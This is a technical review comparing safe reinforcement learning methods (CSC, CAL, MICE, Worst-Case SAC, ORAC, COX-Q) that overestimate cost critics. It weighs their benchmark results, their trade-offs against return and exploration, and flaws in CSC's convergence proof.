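| FetchReach | 5.0 | 8.19 | 3.18 | 3.91 | 1.98 | −1.53 |
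| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 21.82 | 0.32 | 2.71 | 3.19 | 4.13 |

An ordinary critic accounts for most of the reduction in cost. Making the critic conservative lowered the average cost further in only two tasks, CarGoal2 and CarButton1, and by less than 0.4 in each. Bethell and colleagues give uncertainties of 1.4 to 2.7 for those averages, so the differences could easily be due to chance. CSC's high average in HalfCheetah is also very uncertain, at 2.71 ± 5.70.

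Cost alone can be misleading, because an agent that does nothing useful may also do little harm. Bethell and colleagues tested each agent ten times after training. In CarButton2, the agent with the ordinary critic incurred no cost but never completed the task. CSC succeeded in eight of the ten tests, but its average cost was 14.1, almost three times the limit. Bethell and colleagues describe CSC as too conservative, but in this task it was less cautious than the agent with the ordinary critic.

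Bethell and colleagues also compared the critics' predictions in CarGoal2 with a map of the true costs. The conservative critic was better at separating hazardous areas from safe ones, with an error of 0.04 against 0.09, but worse at predicting how cost changes from place to place, with an error of 1.95 against 0.58. They attribute this to CSC raising its estimates uniformly. But adding the same amount everywhere would leave the differences between places unchanged, so the penalty must have distorted the map unevenly. This matters for a DDPG agent because its policy updates follow the slope of the critic's estimates.

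These results are evidence against a large benefit from the penalty, but the experiments are not a replication of the 2021 ones. DDPG's policy outputs a single action instead of a probability distribution, and the filter compares that action with random variations of it. The filter's threshold is fixed at 0.3, and costs are graded rather than binary. The penalty weight is 0.001, 1/500 of the original value. Bethell and colleagues treat the log-sum-exp penalty as standard for CSC, although the original uses the linear form.

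A more serious uncertainty is the direction of the penalty. Bethell and colleagues use a modified version of CSC as their own critic, and the loss they print for it lowers the estimated cost of randomly sampled actions and raises it for recorded ones. CQL does the same to reward estimates, but doing it to cost estimates would make unfamiliar actions look safer. Their explanation of the loss describes the opposite effect, so the formula may be a misprint. If their CSC baseline used the same sign, however, the comparison would not test overestimation. Their published code should make it possible to check.

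## Does overestimating cost improve on Lagrangian methods?

Bharadhwaj and colleagues built CSC on the Lagrangian method, as do several later methods that overestimate cost. A useful test therefore keeps the Lagrangian optimiser and changes only the cost estimate. The methods CAL and MICE have done well in such tests. The evidence for CSC's penalty, which neither of them uses, is much weaker.

Such comparisons are reliable only within one set of experiments, because the same baseline can behave very differently in different implementations. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran trained policies for 100 episodes each on PointGoal1, a task in which a point robot drives to goals past hazards. The cost limit was 25 per episode:

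| Method | Return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

The first three methods add a multiplier to a standard algorithm, and all of them ended at about twice the limit. Only CPO met the limit on average. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite on an older version of the same task with the same limit, where the TRPO and PPO versions satisfied the constraint and CPO did not.

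### A uniform overestimate is only a stricter limit

Suppose a critic overestimates every cost by the same amount $b$. The cost term in the Lagrangian becomes

$$\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[Q_C + b] - d\big) = \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[Q_C] - (d - b)\big)$$

Overestimating the cost of every action by the same amount $b$ has the same effect as using an accurate critic and lowering the limit from $d$ to $d-b$, which is simpler. An overestimate improves on this only if it is larger for some actions than for others, or if it shrinks when the agent no longer needs it.

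Lowering the cost limit inside a Lagrangian method is a strong alternative to overestimating cost. In two simulated locomotion tasks, Tetteh and Fleming found that this brought even the worst 10% of episodes within the real limit, without a collapse in return. The experiments on CAL and MICE don't include a comparison with Lagrangian methods that use a lowered limit.

### CAL: caution where several critics disagree

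SAC-Lagrangian combines a Lagrange multiplier with soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience from a replay buffer. Wu and colleagues measured the bias of its cost critic on two tasks. At various points in training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted costs, and compared the result with the critic's estimate. The estimates were far too low, and the agent satisfied the constraint poorly.

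Their remedy, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains $E$ cost critics on the same data. The critics differ only in their initial weights. CAL then replaces the single estimate with an upper confidence bound:

$$Q_C^{\text{UCB}}(s,a) = \text{mean}_i\, Q_C^i(s,a) + k\cdot\text{std}_i\, Q_C^i(s,a)$$

If four critics estimate costs of 8, 9, 11 and 12, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1.58. The bound adds $k$ standard deviations to the mean, so it is 10.8 with $k=0.5$ and 13.2 with $k=2$. It rises most for unfamiliar actions, because the critics' estimates differ most where data are scarce. Both the policy update and the multiplier update use this bound.

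Wu and colleagues first put the bound into SAC-Lagrangian with $k=2$ and no other change. The cost estimates went from too low to mostly too high, and the agent kept to the cost limit better. But a high bound also rules out good policies, and the multiplier still made the agent's cost repeatedly rise above the limit and fall below it.

CAL's second component addresses the swings. The augmented Lagrangian adds a squared penalty for exceeding the limit, which amounts to replacing $\lambda$ in the policy update with

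$$\tilde\lambda = \max\Big(0,\ \lambda + c\,\big(\mathbb{E}[Q_C^{\text{UCB}}] - d\big)\Big)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose $\lambda = 2$, $c = 10$ and the limit is 10. If the bound is 10.3, the effective multiplier jumps to 5 immediately, while an ordinary multiplier would need many updates to get there. If the bound is 9.7, the effective multiplier is 0 and the agent stops giving up reward for safety it already has. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a large enough $c$, the policy and the multiplier slow down as they approach a locally optimal policy.

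A steadier policy also reduces the overestimate. As the policy settles, the agent collects more data around it, the critics' estimates converge there, and the bound falls towards the true cost. Wu and colleagues observed that the standard deviation across critics declined towards zero and the bound approached the measured cost. The CQL-style penalty doesn't adjust to new data in this way.

### How much of CAL's success comes from the overestimate?

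Wu and colleagues tested CAL on Safety Gym navigation tasks and on simulated robots with a speed limit, using six random seeds per task. One baseline was SAC with a PID Lagrangian multiplier, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel introduced in 2020. A PID multiplier accumulates past violations, as an ordinary multiplier does, but also reacts to the size of the current violation and to how fast cost is rising, which dampens swings in cost.

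With limited data, CAL did better on every task than this rival and two other methods that reuse old experience, and it had far fewer violations during training. Wu and colleagues also compared CAL with five methods that learn only from fresh data, which they trained for 5 million steps. On each task, CAL earned about as much reward as the best of these in far fewer steps. None of the five met the limit on every task, although one, IPO, earned more reward than CAL on several navigation tasks.

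These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the overestimate, because on most tasks CAL also updates its networks 20 times per environment step, more often than the other methods do by default. When Wu and colleagues gave the other methods up to 20 updates per step on two tasks, those methods earned more reward but did not satisfy the constraints any better.

Varying $k$ is more informative, because setting $k=0$ removes only the overestimate and keeps the ensemble, the augmented Lagrangian and the frequent updates. With $k=0$, the agent violated the constraint significantly more often. On PointButton2 and CarButton1, where the robot has to press buttons among obstacles, it never settled on a policy that met the limit. This is good evidence that raising the cost estimate improves a Lagrangian method, at least when the original estimate is too low.

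The useful amount of overestimation was small, however. Wu and colleagues set $k$ to 0.5 on every task except one, where they used 0.8, and found that too large a value reduced reward. The augmented Lagrangian also mattered, because with $c=0$, severe swings hurt both reward and safety. A suitable $c$ ranged from 10 to 1,000 depending on the robot, so it needs tuning. The number of critics mattered less. Wu and colleagues used four or six, and extra critics helped mainly on the harder CarButton2 task.

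Disagreement between critics can also fail to indicate risk. On PointButton2, the bound did not overestimate cost early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to costs being so rare that the critics had trouble learning them. Critics that have seen hardly any costs may all predict a value near zero. Because they agree, the bound then adds little caution early in training, when the agent knows least.

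### CAL in an advertising market

Wu and colleagues also deployed CAL on a real advertising platform, where a policy bids for advertising slots on behalf of 47,244 advertisers. The aim is to maximise what the advertisers pay while each of them gets at least a target return on investment. The platform recorded 51.2 million bids a week for four weeks and updated the policy only once a week, so a bad policy would stay in use for a full week. Each advertiser switched between the algorithms, to make the comparison fairer. In the last two weeks the results were:

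| Method | Payments, week 3 | Violations, week 3 | Payments, week 4 | Violations, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-Case SAC | 0 | 22.57% | 25.61 | 22.70% |
| SAC with PID Lagrangian | 29.71 | 23.12% | 58.22 | 23.07% |
| CVPO | 25.20 | 21.38% | 51.06 | 20.52% |
| CUP | 59.47 | 20.88% | 95.80 | 19.50% |
| CAL | 208.65 | 18.15% | 226.37 | 17.26% |

CAL had the highest payments and the fewest violations in both weeks. Its lead in payments is hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues normalised the figures for confidentiality, and the lowest value is zero. Its violation rate was still above 17%, though in week 4 it was about six percentage points lower than the PID Lagrangian's. As in the simulations, that gap reflects all of CAL's changes together. The constraint also differs from a robot's, because bidding starts in violation and can meet the target only as revenue comes in.

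### MICE: a memory of costly states

Critics that learn from fresh data can also underestimate cost. Gao and colleagues examined two methods with such critics, CPO and a PID Lagrangian method, and compared the critics' estimates with average costs over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The estimates were consistently too low across several tasks.

Their method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), stores the states in which the most recent policy incurred a cost. For each new state, the program finds the ten most similar states in this memory and calculates an extra cost, which they call the intrinsic cost:

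$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{l_i^2 + \xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001$$

Here $l_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th stored state. Ten exact matches give 3.16, ten matches at a distance of 0.1 give 0.95, and ten at a distance of 1 give 0.1. After normalising this value, the program adds it to the Bellman target with a weight $\beta$:

$$Q_C(s,a) \leftarrow c + \beta c^I + \gamma\,Q_C(s',a')$$

Bellman updates carry the extra cost back to earlier states, so the critic's estimates rise in the states leading to a known hazard as well as at the hazard.

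To keep the estimates from rising too far, MICE adjusts the weight after each update:

$$\beta_{n+1} = \max\Big(0,\ \gamma^n\Big(\beta_n - \frac{\eta\,\epsilon_n}{c^I}\Big)\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\epsilon_n$ is the critic's estimate minus the cost measured in recent runs. Suppose the weight is 0.5, the step size is 0.1 and the intrinsic cost is 1. If the critic's estimate is too low by 2, the weight rises to 0.7, and if it is too high by 2, the weight drops to 0.3, in both cases before multiplication by $\gamma^n$.

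That factor makes the extra cost temporary. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is 0.37 after 100 updates and 0.007 after 500, so the weight shrinks towards zero even if the critic still underestimates cost. Gao and colleagues need this decay to prove that the estimates converge to the true values. Their proof also assumes a table of estimates and unlimited visits to every state and action. A neural network's estimates may still be biased when the extra cost has gone.

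MICE also has a proven worst-case limit on cost after each policy update. This limit contains the same policy-change term as CSC's theorem and, with MICE's settings, is just as loose in practice. However, CSC's overestimate $\Delta$ can have the wrong sign. MICE avoids this problem because its bound subtracts the total intrinsic cost, which is never negative.

### What happens when only the estimate changes

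Gao and colleagues added their cost estimate, MICE, to PID Lagrangian and to CPO and compared each with its original version, using the same network sizes and learning rates, which makes this close to an ideal test. They trained for 10 million steps with six seeds and a cost limit of 25, on navigation tasks and on running tasks with a speed limit. In both pairs, the MICE version satisfied the constraint better and earned similar or higher reward. Where an original method earned more, as CPO did in one car task, it exceeded the cost limit. On the running tasks, MICE stayed within the limit throughout training. The paper reports its results only as curves, so the average reduction in cost is unknown.

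Two further experiments compared MICE with simpler ways of raising the cost estimate. In one, two cost critics were trained under PID Lagrangian and the higher estimate was used, whereas the standard remedy for overestimated reward uses the lower one. This reduced the underestimate on two navigation tasks but didn't eliminate it, and MICE kept to the cost limit better. Gao and colleagues think the two critics' errors were too similar for using the higher estimate to correct them.

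In the other experiment, a constant of 3, 5 or 15 replaced the intrinsic cost. Reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A larger overestimate is therefore not always safer, and adding the same amount everywhere gives the policy no information about which states to avoid.

MICE's estimates also ended up close to the measured costs. Much of its benefit probably came from removing an underestimate, and CAL's bound likewise moves towards the true cost. The two methods are better evidence for correcting a critic that underestimates cost than for keeping a critic pessimistic after it has enough data, which the CQL-style penalty can do.

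### Worst-Case SAC: limiting the bad episodes

Even when its average cost is estimated accurately, a policy can meet the cost limit and still be seriously dangerous in some episodes. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit.

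Worst-Case SAC (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps the multiplier of SAC-Lagrangian but constrains the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction of outcomes. In the example, the CVaR of the worst 10% is 100. The original version estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of future cost and assumes a normal distribution. For the worst 10%, this gives

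$$\text{CVaR}_{0.1} = \mu + 1.75\,\sigma$$

Worst-Case SAC's formula looks like CAL's, but its $\sigma$ measures how much the outcome itself varies, rather than how much the critics disagree. More data can reduce the critics' disagreement, but it cannot reduce variation from causes such as a gust of wind that knocks over one robot in fifty.

The normal distribution can fit rare accidents poorly. In the example above, the standard deviation is 30, so the formula gives 63 instead of 100. A later version of Worst-Case SAC replaces the normal distribution with estimated quantiles.

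Worst-Case SAC has had mixed results against Lagrangian baselines. Zhang and colleagues found that it violated constraints less than SAC-Lagrangian but earned much less reward. In Wu and colleagues' experiments it did worse than CAL, perhaps because its variance estimate was less stable than the spread of an ensemble. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) reports better results for a newer CVaR method, which had the lowest cost in seven of ten tasks. That method also changes how the reward critics learn, so its cost estimate may not fully explain the improvement.

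Tetteh and Fleming tested the tail estimate more directly by giving SAC-Lagrangian a critic that predicts 32 quantiles of future cost. They penalised the highest quantiles and adjusted the multiplier according to the worst recent episodes. On PointGoal1 and PointButton1, no setting brought the worst 10% of episodes within the limit, and return approached zero as the penalty grew. On several running tasks, the method did keep the worst episodes within the limit, but so did an average-cost critic combined with more exploratory data collection.

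### Taking the highest of four estimates

A designer can also train several critics and use the highest estimate. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of four estimates averages about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, roughly twice CAL's usual margin of 0.5.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to an agent that has finished training. The agent adapts to a new task by taking its recent history as input, while its network weights stay fixed. For each candidate action, the program compares the highest of four cost estimates with the cost the agent may still incur in that episode. If the estimate is higher, the program makes the action less likely. The agent's policy comes from SCARED, a method that already uses a Lagrangian penalty in training.

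In a small grid world with hidden hazards, SCARED alone had an average return of 0.63 and an average cost of 1.66. A version with a single critic improved these to 0.77 and 1.24, so much of the gain didn't require taking the maximum over several critics. With two critics, cost rose to 1.36, but with four it fell to 0.92 and return rose to 0.90. These results come from a single environment, and the agents with critics also learned their internal representation differently from SCARED.

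Kwon and colleagues also checked how often an estimate was at least as high as the immediate cost plus the discounted estimate for the next step, as an upper bound on future cost should be. Using the maximum of the critics instead of their average raised this share from 79% to 90% for a simulated car, but lowered it from 93% to 90% for a point robot. Taking the maximum also raises the estimate for the next step, so it doesn't guarantee a consistent upper bound.

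### When each method is cautious

The methods all raise cost estimates, but in response to different things:

| Method | What raises the estimate | When the increase fades | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC's CQL-style penalty | The policy chooses an action more often than the buffer contains it | When policy and buffer agree | One more sampled action per stored state |
| CAL | The critics disagree | As more data bring them into agreement | Four or six cost critics, usually with 20 updates per step |
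| MICE | The state resembles recent costly states | As $\beta$ shrinks or the memory changes | A search for similar states, which grows with the memory |
| Worst-Case SAC | Future cost varies widely | When outcomes become more predictable | A variance or quantile estimate |
| Latent Q-Barrier | One of four critics gives a high estimate | As the critics agree | Four critics, and up to eight candidate actions per step in continuous tasks |

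The four-legged robot's leap in the earlier example has a true risk of 0.02. Even after 10,000 recorded leaps, the CQL-style formula adds 0.95 to the estimate, because the policy proposes leaping far more often than leaps appear in the buffer. CAL would probably add very little, because its critics would have trained on all those leaps. MICE would add something only if the robot's state resembled those where it had recently fallen. Worst-Case SAC would add about 0.25 under the normal formula, and more data would not change that.

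The CQL-style penalty has an advantage before the robot has ever fallen. At that stage, MICE's memory is empty and CAL's critics may all predict almost no risk, but the penalty still raises the estimated risk of an action that is rare in the buffer if the policy starts to favour it. The penalty also requires the least computation of these methods during training.

### Has anyone tested the CQL-style penalty itself?

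Zhang and colleagues make the closest comparison with SAC-Lagrangian. Their algorithm, CDMPO, trains its cost critic with the same kind of penalty as CSC. It adjusts its multiplier with a version of PID control that limits the influence of large early violations.

CDMPO also samples several actions at each step and executes the one with the lowest estimated cost. Like CSC's filter, this keeps rejected actions out of the buffer, so the penalty reinforces the critic's existing ranking of actions, whether or not that ranking is correct.

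Zhang and colleagues trained CDMPO for 10 million steps on CarGoal1 and PointGoal1, with a cost limit of 25 and four runs per task. It earned the highest return and had fewer violations during training than the other methods. SAC-Lagrangian also earned good reward but often exceeded the limit. The Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO stayed within the limit but earned less reward.

The result is encouraging for CDMPO as a whole, but CDMPO also differs from SAC-Lagrangian in its policy optimiser, its multiplier, its action selection and its critics, which predict a distribution of outcomes instead of an average. Any of these differences could account for the fewer violations. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without the conservative loss, but only on CarGoal1 and with cautious action selection still in place. That experiment can show what the loss adds to an agent that already filters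 its actions, but not whether it improves a plain Lagrangian method.

The experiments by Bethell and colleagues, in which a conservative critic did little better than an ordinary one, don't settle the matter either, because the sign of their penalty may be printed wrongly. A decisive test, which would take little compute, would add the penalty with the correct sign and no action filter to SAC-Lagrangian or PID Lagrangian, and compare the result with the original method at both the normal limit and a stricter one. Adding CAL's bound to the same optimiser would then show whether the penalty, which takes less compute, can replace an ensemble.

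## How much exploration and return does the caution cost?

Overestimating the risk of an action prevents an accident only if the action really is dangerous. If the action is safe, the agent loses the reward it would have brought. The agent may never learn that the action was safe, because an action it doesn't take produces no data.

### Caution that confirms itself

Suppose the four-legged robot can take a shortcut with a true risk of 0.01. The filter rejects any action with an estimated risk above 0.05, a much looser threshold than CSC's own. The penalty weight $\alpha$ is 0.05, the Bellman targets are exact, and the policy proposes the shortcut 10% of the time. If the shortcut makes up 1% of the buffer, its estimated risk is

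$$0.01 + 0.05\left(\frac{0.10}{0.01} - 1\right) = 0.46$$

and the filter refuses it. An accurate critic without the penalty would have estimated 0.01 and let it through.

The estimate drops to 0.05 only when the shortcut makes up about 5.6% of the buffer. If the robot has taken the shortcut on 10 of 1,000 visits, it would have to take it on each of the next 49 to reach that share, but the filter blocks every attempt. After another 1,000 visits without the shortcut, its share is 0.5% and the estimate is 0.96.

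The robot can still escape this loop if its policy proposes the shortcut less often. With these numbers, the filter accepts the shortcut whenever the policy proposes it at most 1.8 times as often as it appears in the buffer. Once policy updates have cut the proposals from 10% to 1.8%, the robot can take the shortcut again. The shortcut's share of the buffer then grows, and the policy can propose it more often if the reward justifies it. The penalty therefore limits how quickly the policy can adopt new behaviour. Going from 1% to 10% takes four rounds, because the buffer has to catch up each time. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the permitted ratio is only 1.08, and the same increase takes about 30 rounds.

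If the policy stops proposing the shortcut altogether, the agent never tries it and can't correct a false alarm about it. CSC also makes correction less likely by executing the action with the lowest estimated risk out of 100 candidates, so an unfamiliar action must have a lower estimate than the familiar ones as well as pass the threshold. However, Gao and colleagues note that overestimates spread less through Bellman updates because the policy tends to avoid the actions concerned. A false alarm may therefore stay confined to those actions.

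Setting $\alpha$ to zero would not remove the problem entirely, because early accidents can have the same effect without any conservative penalty. Mani and colleagues trained an ordinary value-based agent to cross a small island, where stepping into water ended the episode with a negative reward. The agent came to rate every state as poor. It then stepped back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out, so it avoided the water but rarely reached the goal. A second agent, which also received the distance to the nearest water, explored more of the island and learned the best route.

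### Fewer policies to choose from

Caution also has a cost when the agent explores well. Wu and colleagues point out that if the estimated cost of every policy is at least its true cost, then

$$\{\pi : \hat J_C(\pi) \le d\} \subseteq \{\pi : J_C(\pi) \le d\}$$

where $\hat J_C$ is the estimated cost and $d$ the limit. Every policy that passes the test is safe, but some safe policies fail it.

Suppose the risk limit is 0.05. A fast gait has a true risk of 0.04 but an estimated risk of 0.07, and a slower gait has a true risk of 0.02 and an estimated risk of 0.03. The robot has to use the slower gait, although both are safe. The overestimate would not have reduced return if the fastest gait had also been the safest. But where a safety limit matters, the best policy usually has a risk close to the limit, so even a small overestimate can exclude it.

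The multiplier $\lambda$ is a rough guide to the lost return. At the best policy, it is the rate at which return rises as the limit is loosened, so a small uniform overestimate $b$ lowers the return by about $\lambda b$. With a multiplier of 4, overestimating cost by 0.1 lowers the return by about 0.4.

This loss can be temporary. CAL's margin shrinks as its critics' estimates get closer together, and MICE reduces its added cost when estimates exceed measured costs. CSC's penalty on a policy fades only when the buffer contains similar behavior, so the robot would first have to behave like the policy being excluded. Besides rejecting safe policies, CSC's test can accept some unsafe ones, because its critic can underestimate the risk of a policy it wasn't trained on.

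### CSC's convergence theorem

Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that the safety constraint slows learning only mildly. Their Theorem 2 bounds the gap between the best return $J_R^*$ and the return after $T$ policy updates:

$$J_R^* - J_R^{(T)} \le \frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{\eta T} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,T} + \frac{K}{\eta T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lambda^{(t)}$$

$$K \le (1-\chi) + \frac{4\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

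Here $\eta$ is the policy's learning rate. The first two terms come from an earlier result on unconstrained learning and shrink as $1/T$. The constraint adds the third term, and $K$ determines its size.

A stricter limit $\chi$ raises $K$, as expected if safety slows learning, but the effect is tiny. With the published settings, the second part of $K$ is about 5,600, and lowering $\chi$ from 0.05 to zero adds 0.05 to that.

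The third term vanishes only if the sum of the multipliers grows more slowly than $T$. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say the sum is bounded because the multiplier strictly decreases during training, but a working multiplier has to rise when the robot falls too often. Even if the multiplier only decreased, say from 2 towards 1, the sum would still grow in proportion to $T$, and the third term would level off at $K/\eta$. When the constraint matters, the multiplier normally settles at a positive value, so the third term does not vanish.

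The proof also has a different sign from the theorem. It arrives at

$$K = (1-\chi) + \left(1 - \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}\right) + 2\zeta$$

where $\Delta$ is the critic's overestimate and $\zeta$ the sampling error. Inserting the overestimate that Theorem 1 requires gives a $K$ of about −5,600 instead of +5,600. The printed version is a looser bound that follows from this one, but it hides an odd consequence. Every additional 0.01 of overestimate lowers $K$ by 2, so a more pessimistic critic seems to make the agent learn faster.

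The cause is a faulty step in the proof. The proof shows that the cost advantages of the optimal policy and the current policy are each at most some number $B$, then takes their difference to be at most $2B$. But if $B$ and both advantages are −1, the difference is 0, which is more than −2. Since $B$ contains $-\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, a large overestimate makes it negative and the error serious.

In the line before this step, the constraint's effect on the bound depends on the estimated cost advantage of the optimal policy's actions minus that of the current policy's. This leads to the more plausible conclusion that the bound gets worse if the critic overestimates the risk of the optimal policy's actions more than that of the current policy's, as it does with the unfamiliar shortcut.

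Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that a very large overestimate would improve the bound in Theorem 2 but make the algorithm impractical, because the filter would reject every action. The theorem therefore gives no reliable estimate of how much caution reduces exploration and return, so that estimate has to come from the experiments.

### Stricter limits in practice

Bharadhwaj and colleagues ran CSC with several values of the failure limit $\chi$ on all five of their tasks. Stricter limits reduced failures per episode in every task, but also slowed the growth in reward. They present this as agreement with Theorem 2, but the theorem's dependence on $\chi$ is far too weak to explain a visible slowdown. More likely, a stricter limit raises the multiplier, so each policy update gives less weight to reward.

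These runs measure how much exploration and return are lost under a stricter limit, which has the same effect as overestimating every action's risk by the same amount. The conservative penalty raises some estimates much more than others, so these runs don't measure its effect. The runs with different values of $\alpha$ showed almost no effect.

Mani and colleagues found that caution also lowered final performance. They tested different methods on two tasks, one in which a robot hand turns a pen and one in which a four-legged robot runs, and varied the emphasis on safety by raising the initial multiplier or tightening the cost limit. For every agent, more emphasis on safety meant fewer failures during training and a lower return at the end. Agents that also received a prediction of how soon a failure might occur got a better return for the same number of failures, so some of the loss came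 from poor information about risk and was avoidable.

### Exploring optimistically while learning cautiously

An agent can use one policy to collect data and train another for later use. Some recent methods use this to make the final policy cautious and the exploring policy optimistic. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, ORAC, which builds on Worst-Case SAC, an algorithm that limits the average cost of the worst episodes.

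ORAC trains several cost critics and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation from their mean, whereas CAL adds it. For reward, it adds a multiple of the standard deviation. An action the critics disagree about therefore looks both cheaper and more rewarding than their average suggests. At each step, the program shifts the policy's proposed action a limited distance in the direction that improves

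$$\hat Q_R^{\text{high}}(s,a) - \bar\lambda\,\hat Q_C^{\text{low}}(s,a), \qquad \bar\lambda = \max\big(0,\ \lambda - (d - \hat Q_C^{\text{low}}(s,a))\big)$$

If the multiplier $\lambda$ is 3 and the limit is 5, the weight on cost drops to 1 when the optimistic cost estimate is 3 and rises to 4 when the estimate is 6. The permitted shift shrinks to zero during training, and the policy and critics learn from the data in the usual cautious way.

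McCarthy and colleagues first tested ORAC in a maze with two routes to the goal. The long route always costs 4, within the limit of 5. The short one usually costs 2, but costs 20 if a guard is present, which happens in 10% or 15% of episodes. An agent that limits the worst 5% of outcomes should take the long route. With a guard in 15% of episodes, Worst-Case SAC learned to do so in six of ten runs, and ORAC in all ten. With a guard in 10%, the counts were three and eight. In its failed runs, Worst-Case SAC took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to an overestimate of the long route's cost, which would make it a case of self-confirming caution. They had also placed a small reward along the long route to encourage exploration, so optimism doesn't fully explain ORAC's success.

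The gains were smaller in more complex tasks. Two of them were the navigation tasks PointGoal1 and PointButton1. In the third, CityLearn, an agent manages a building's energy use and temperature through random power cuts. The results after training were:

| Task | Cost limit | Method | Return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 10 | SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 |
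| | | Worst-Case SAC | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| | | ORAC | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| PointButton1 | 10 | SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 |
| | | Worst-Case SAC | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| | | ORAC | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| CityLearn | 720 | SAC-Lagrangian | −606 | 773 | 861 |
| | | Worst-Case SAC | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
| | | ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

The last column covers the worst half of episodes in the first two tasks and the worst 5% in CityLearn. On the navigation tasks, the differences between ORAC and Worst-Case SAC are smaller than the variation between runs. Caution reduced return only slightly there, so there was little for ORAC to recover. In CityLearn, caution reduced return a lot, and ORAC recovered about a seventh of the return lost relative to SAC-Lagrangian. A safe agent could not have recovered all of the rest, because SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the limit.

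These costs were all measured on the finished policies. McCarthy and colleagues say ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration and aims only for a policy that is safe once deployed.

### Putting a limit on optimism

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, which is meant to control cost while the agent collects data. COX-Q shifts actions as ORAC does, but restricts the direction and size of the shift.

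Where the estimated cost is within the limit, the program shifts the action based on reward alone. Where it is above the limit, the program uses the usual combination of reward and cost, unless that direction would lower the optimistic reward estimate or raise the optimistic cost estimate. In that case, it uses the closest direction that does neither. The size of the shift depends on how much of the cost limit remains. For example, if the limit is 10, the average estimate is 9, and cost rises by 0.5 per unit of shift, the program shifts the action by at most 2 units. It also lowers the maximum shift when the cost in recent data exceeds the limit.

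Li and colleagues found that COX-Q earned high returns with almost no cost in tests on simulated robots with a speed limit. During data collection, its cost stayed near or below the cost limit (given as 5 in one place and 25 in another), especially in the middle and later parts of training. A version with the same critics but ORAC's exploration incurred more cost during training. On five navigation tasks, COX-Q's returns matched or exceeded those of the other methods, but its exploration rule made little difference. The directions for reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of early steps on these tasks.

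The clearest figures on data collection come from a driving simulator, where a car has to overtake, turn left at a junction without traffic lights, or turn left at a T-junction. Li and colleagues trained each method once per scenario for 512,000 steps, then tested it in 2,000 episodes. In the table, test failures are collisions, leaving the road and serious rule violations, while the training column counts only the first two. A timeout means the car didn't reach its goal within 60 seconds.

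| Scenario | Method | Unsafe events in training | Test failures | Test timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | SAC-Lagrangian | 1,570 | 196 | 2 |
| | CAL | 1,544 | 193 | 1 |
| | ORAC | 3,215 | 100 | 887 |
| | COX-Q | 1,665 | 103 | 0 |
| Intersection | SAC-Lagrangian | 1,755 | 53 | 0 |
| | CAL | 739 | 24 | 1 |
| | ORAC | 3,589 | 19 | 12 |
| | COX-Q | 1,123 | 14 | 0 |
| T-junction | SAC-Lagrangian | 1,965 | 81 | 0 |
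| | CAL | 1,675 | 36 | 17 |
| | ORAC | 3,837 | 33 | 86 |
| | COX-Q | 1,794 | 21 | 5 |

ORAC and COX-Q used the same type of critic here, so the comparison mainly reflects how they explored. ORAC had at least about twice as many unsafe events as COX-Q during training. Its car still failed to finish 887 of the 2,000 overtaking tests in time, so optimistic exploration can evidently produce an overly cautious policy too.

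CAL, the cautious method, had the fewest unsafe events in training in all three scenarios. COX-Q had 624 more in total, about 16%, but 115 fewer failures in 6,000 test episodes. If all these events are equally harmful, COX-Q's avoided failures offset its extra unsafe events only once the trained policy has completed about 33,000 drives. That is worthwhile in a simulator or for a fleet that will share the policy, but probably not for a single robot that breaks when it falls. Each method was trained only once, so the exact figures could easily have been different, and COX-Q and CAL also use different critics.

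Li and colleagues also found that CAL's usual 20 updates per environment step quickly made the policy too conservative and held back its return in their tasks, where the cost signal is only 0 or 1. They therefore used one update per step, so the CAL in the table is less cautious than the original.

### When the critics are wrong

COX-Q needs accurate critics to control cost. Li and colleagues acknowledge that early in training, when data are scarce, the method does not effectively control the cost incurred while collecting more. On the navigation tasks, its critics underestimated cost at first, and the agent exceeded the cost limit in both training and tests. Conservative critics are meant to prevent this underestimation, which Li and colleagues conclude is the main obstacle in tasks where costs are rare, more than the way the agent explores.

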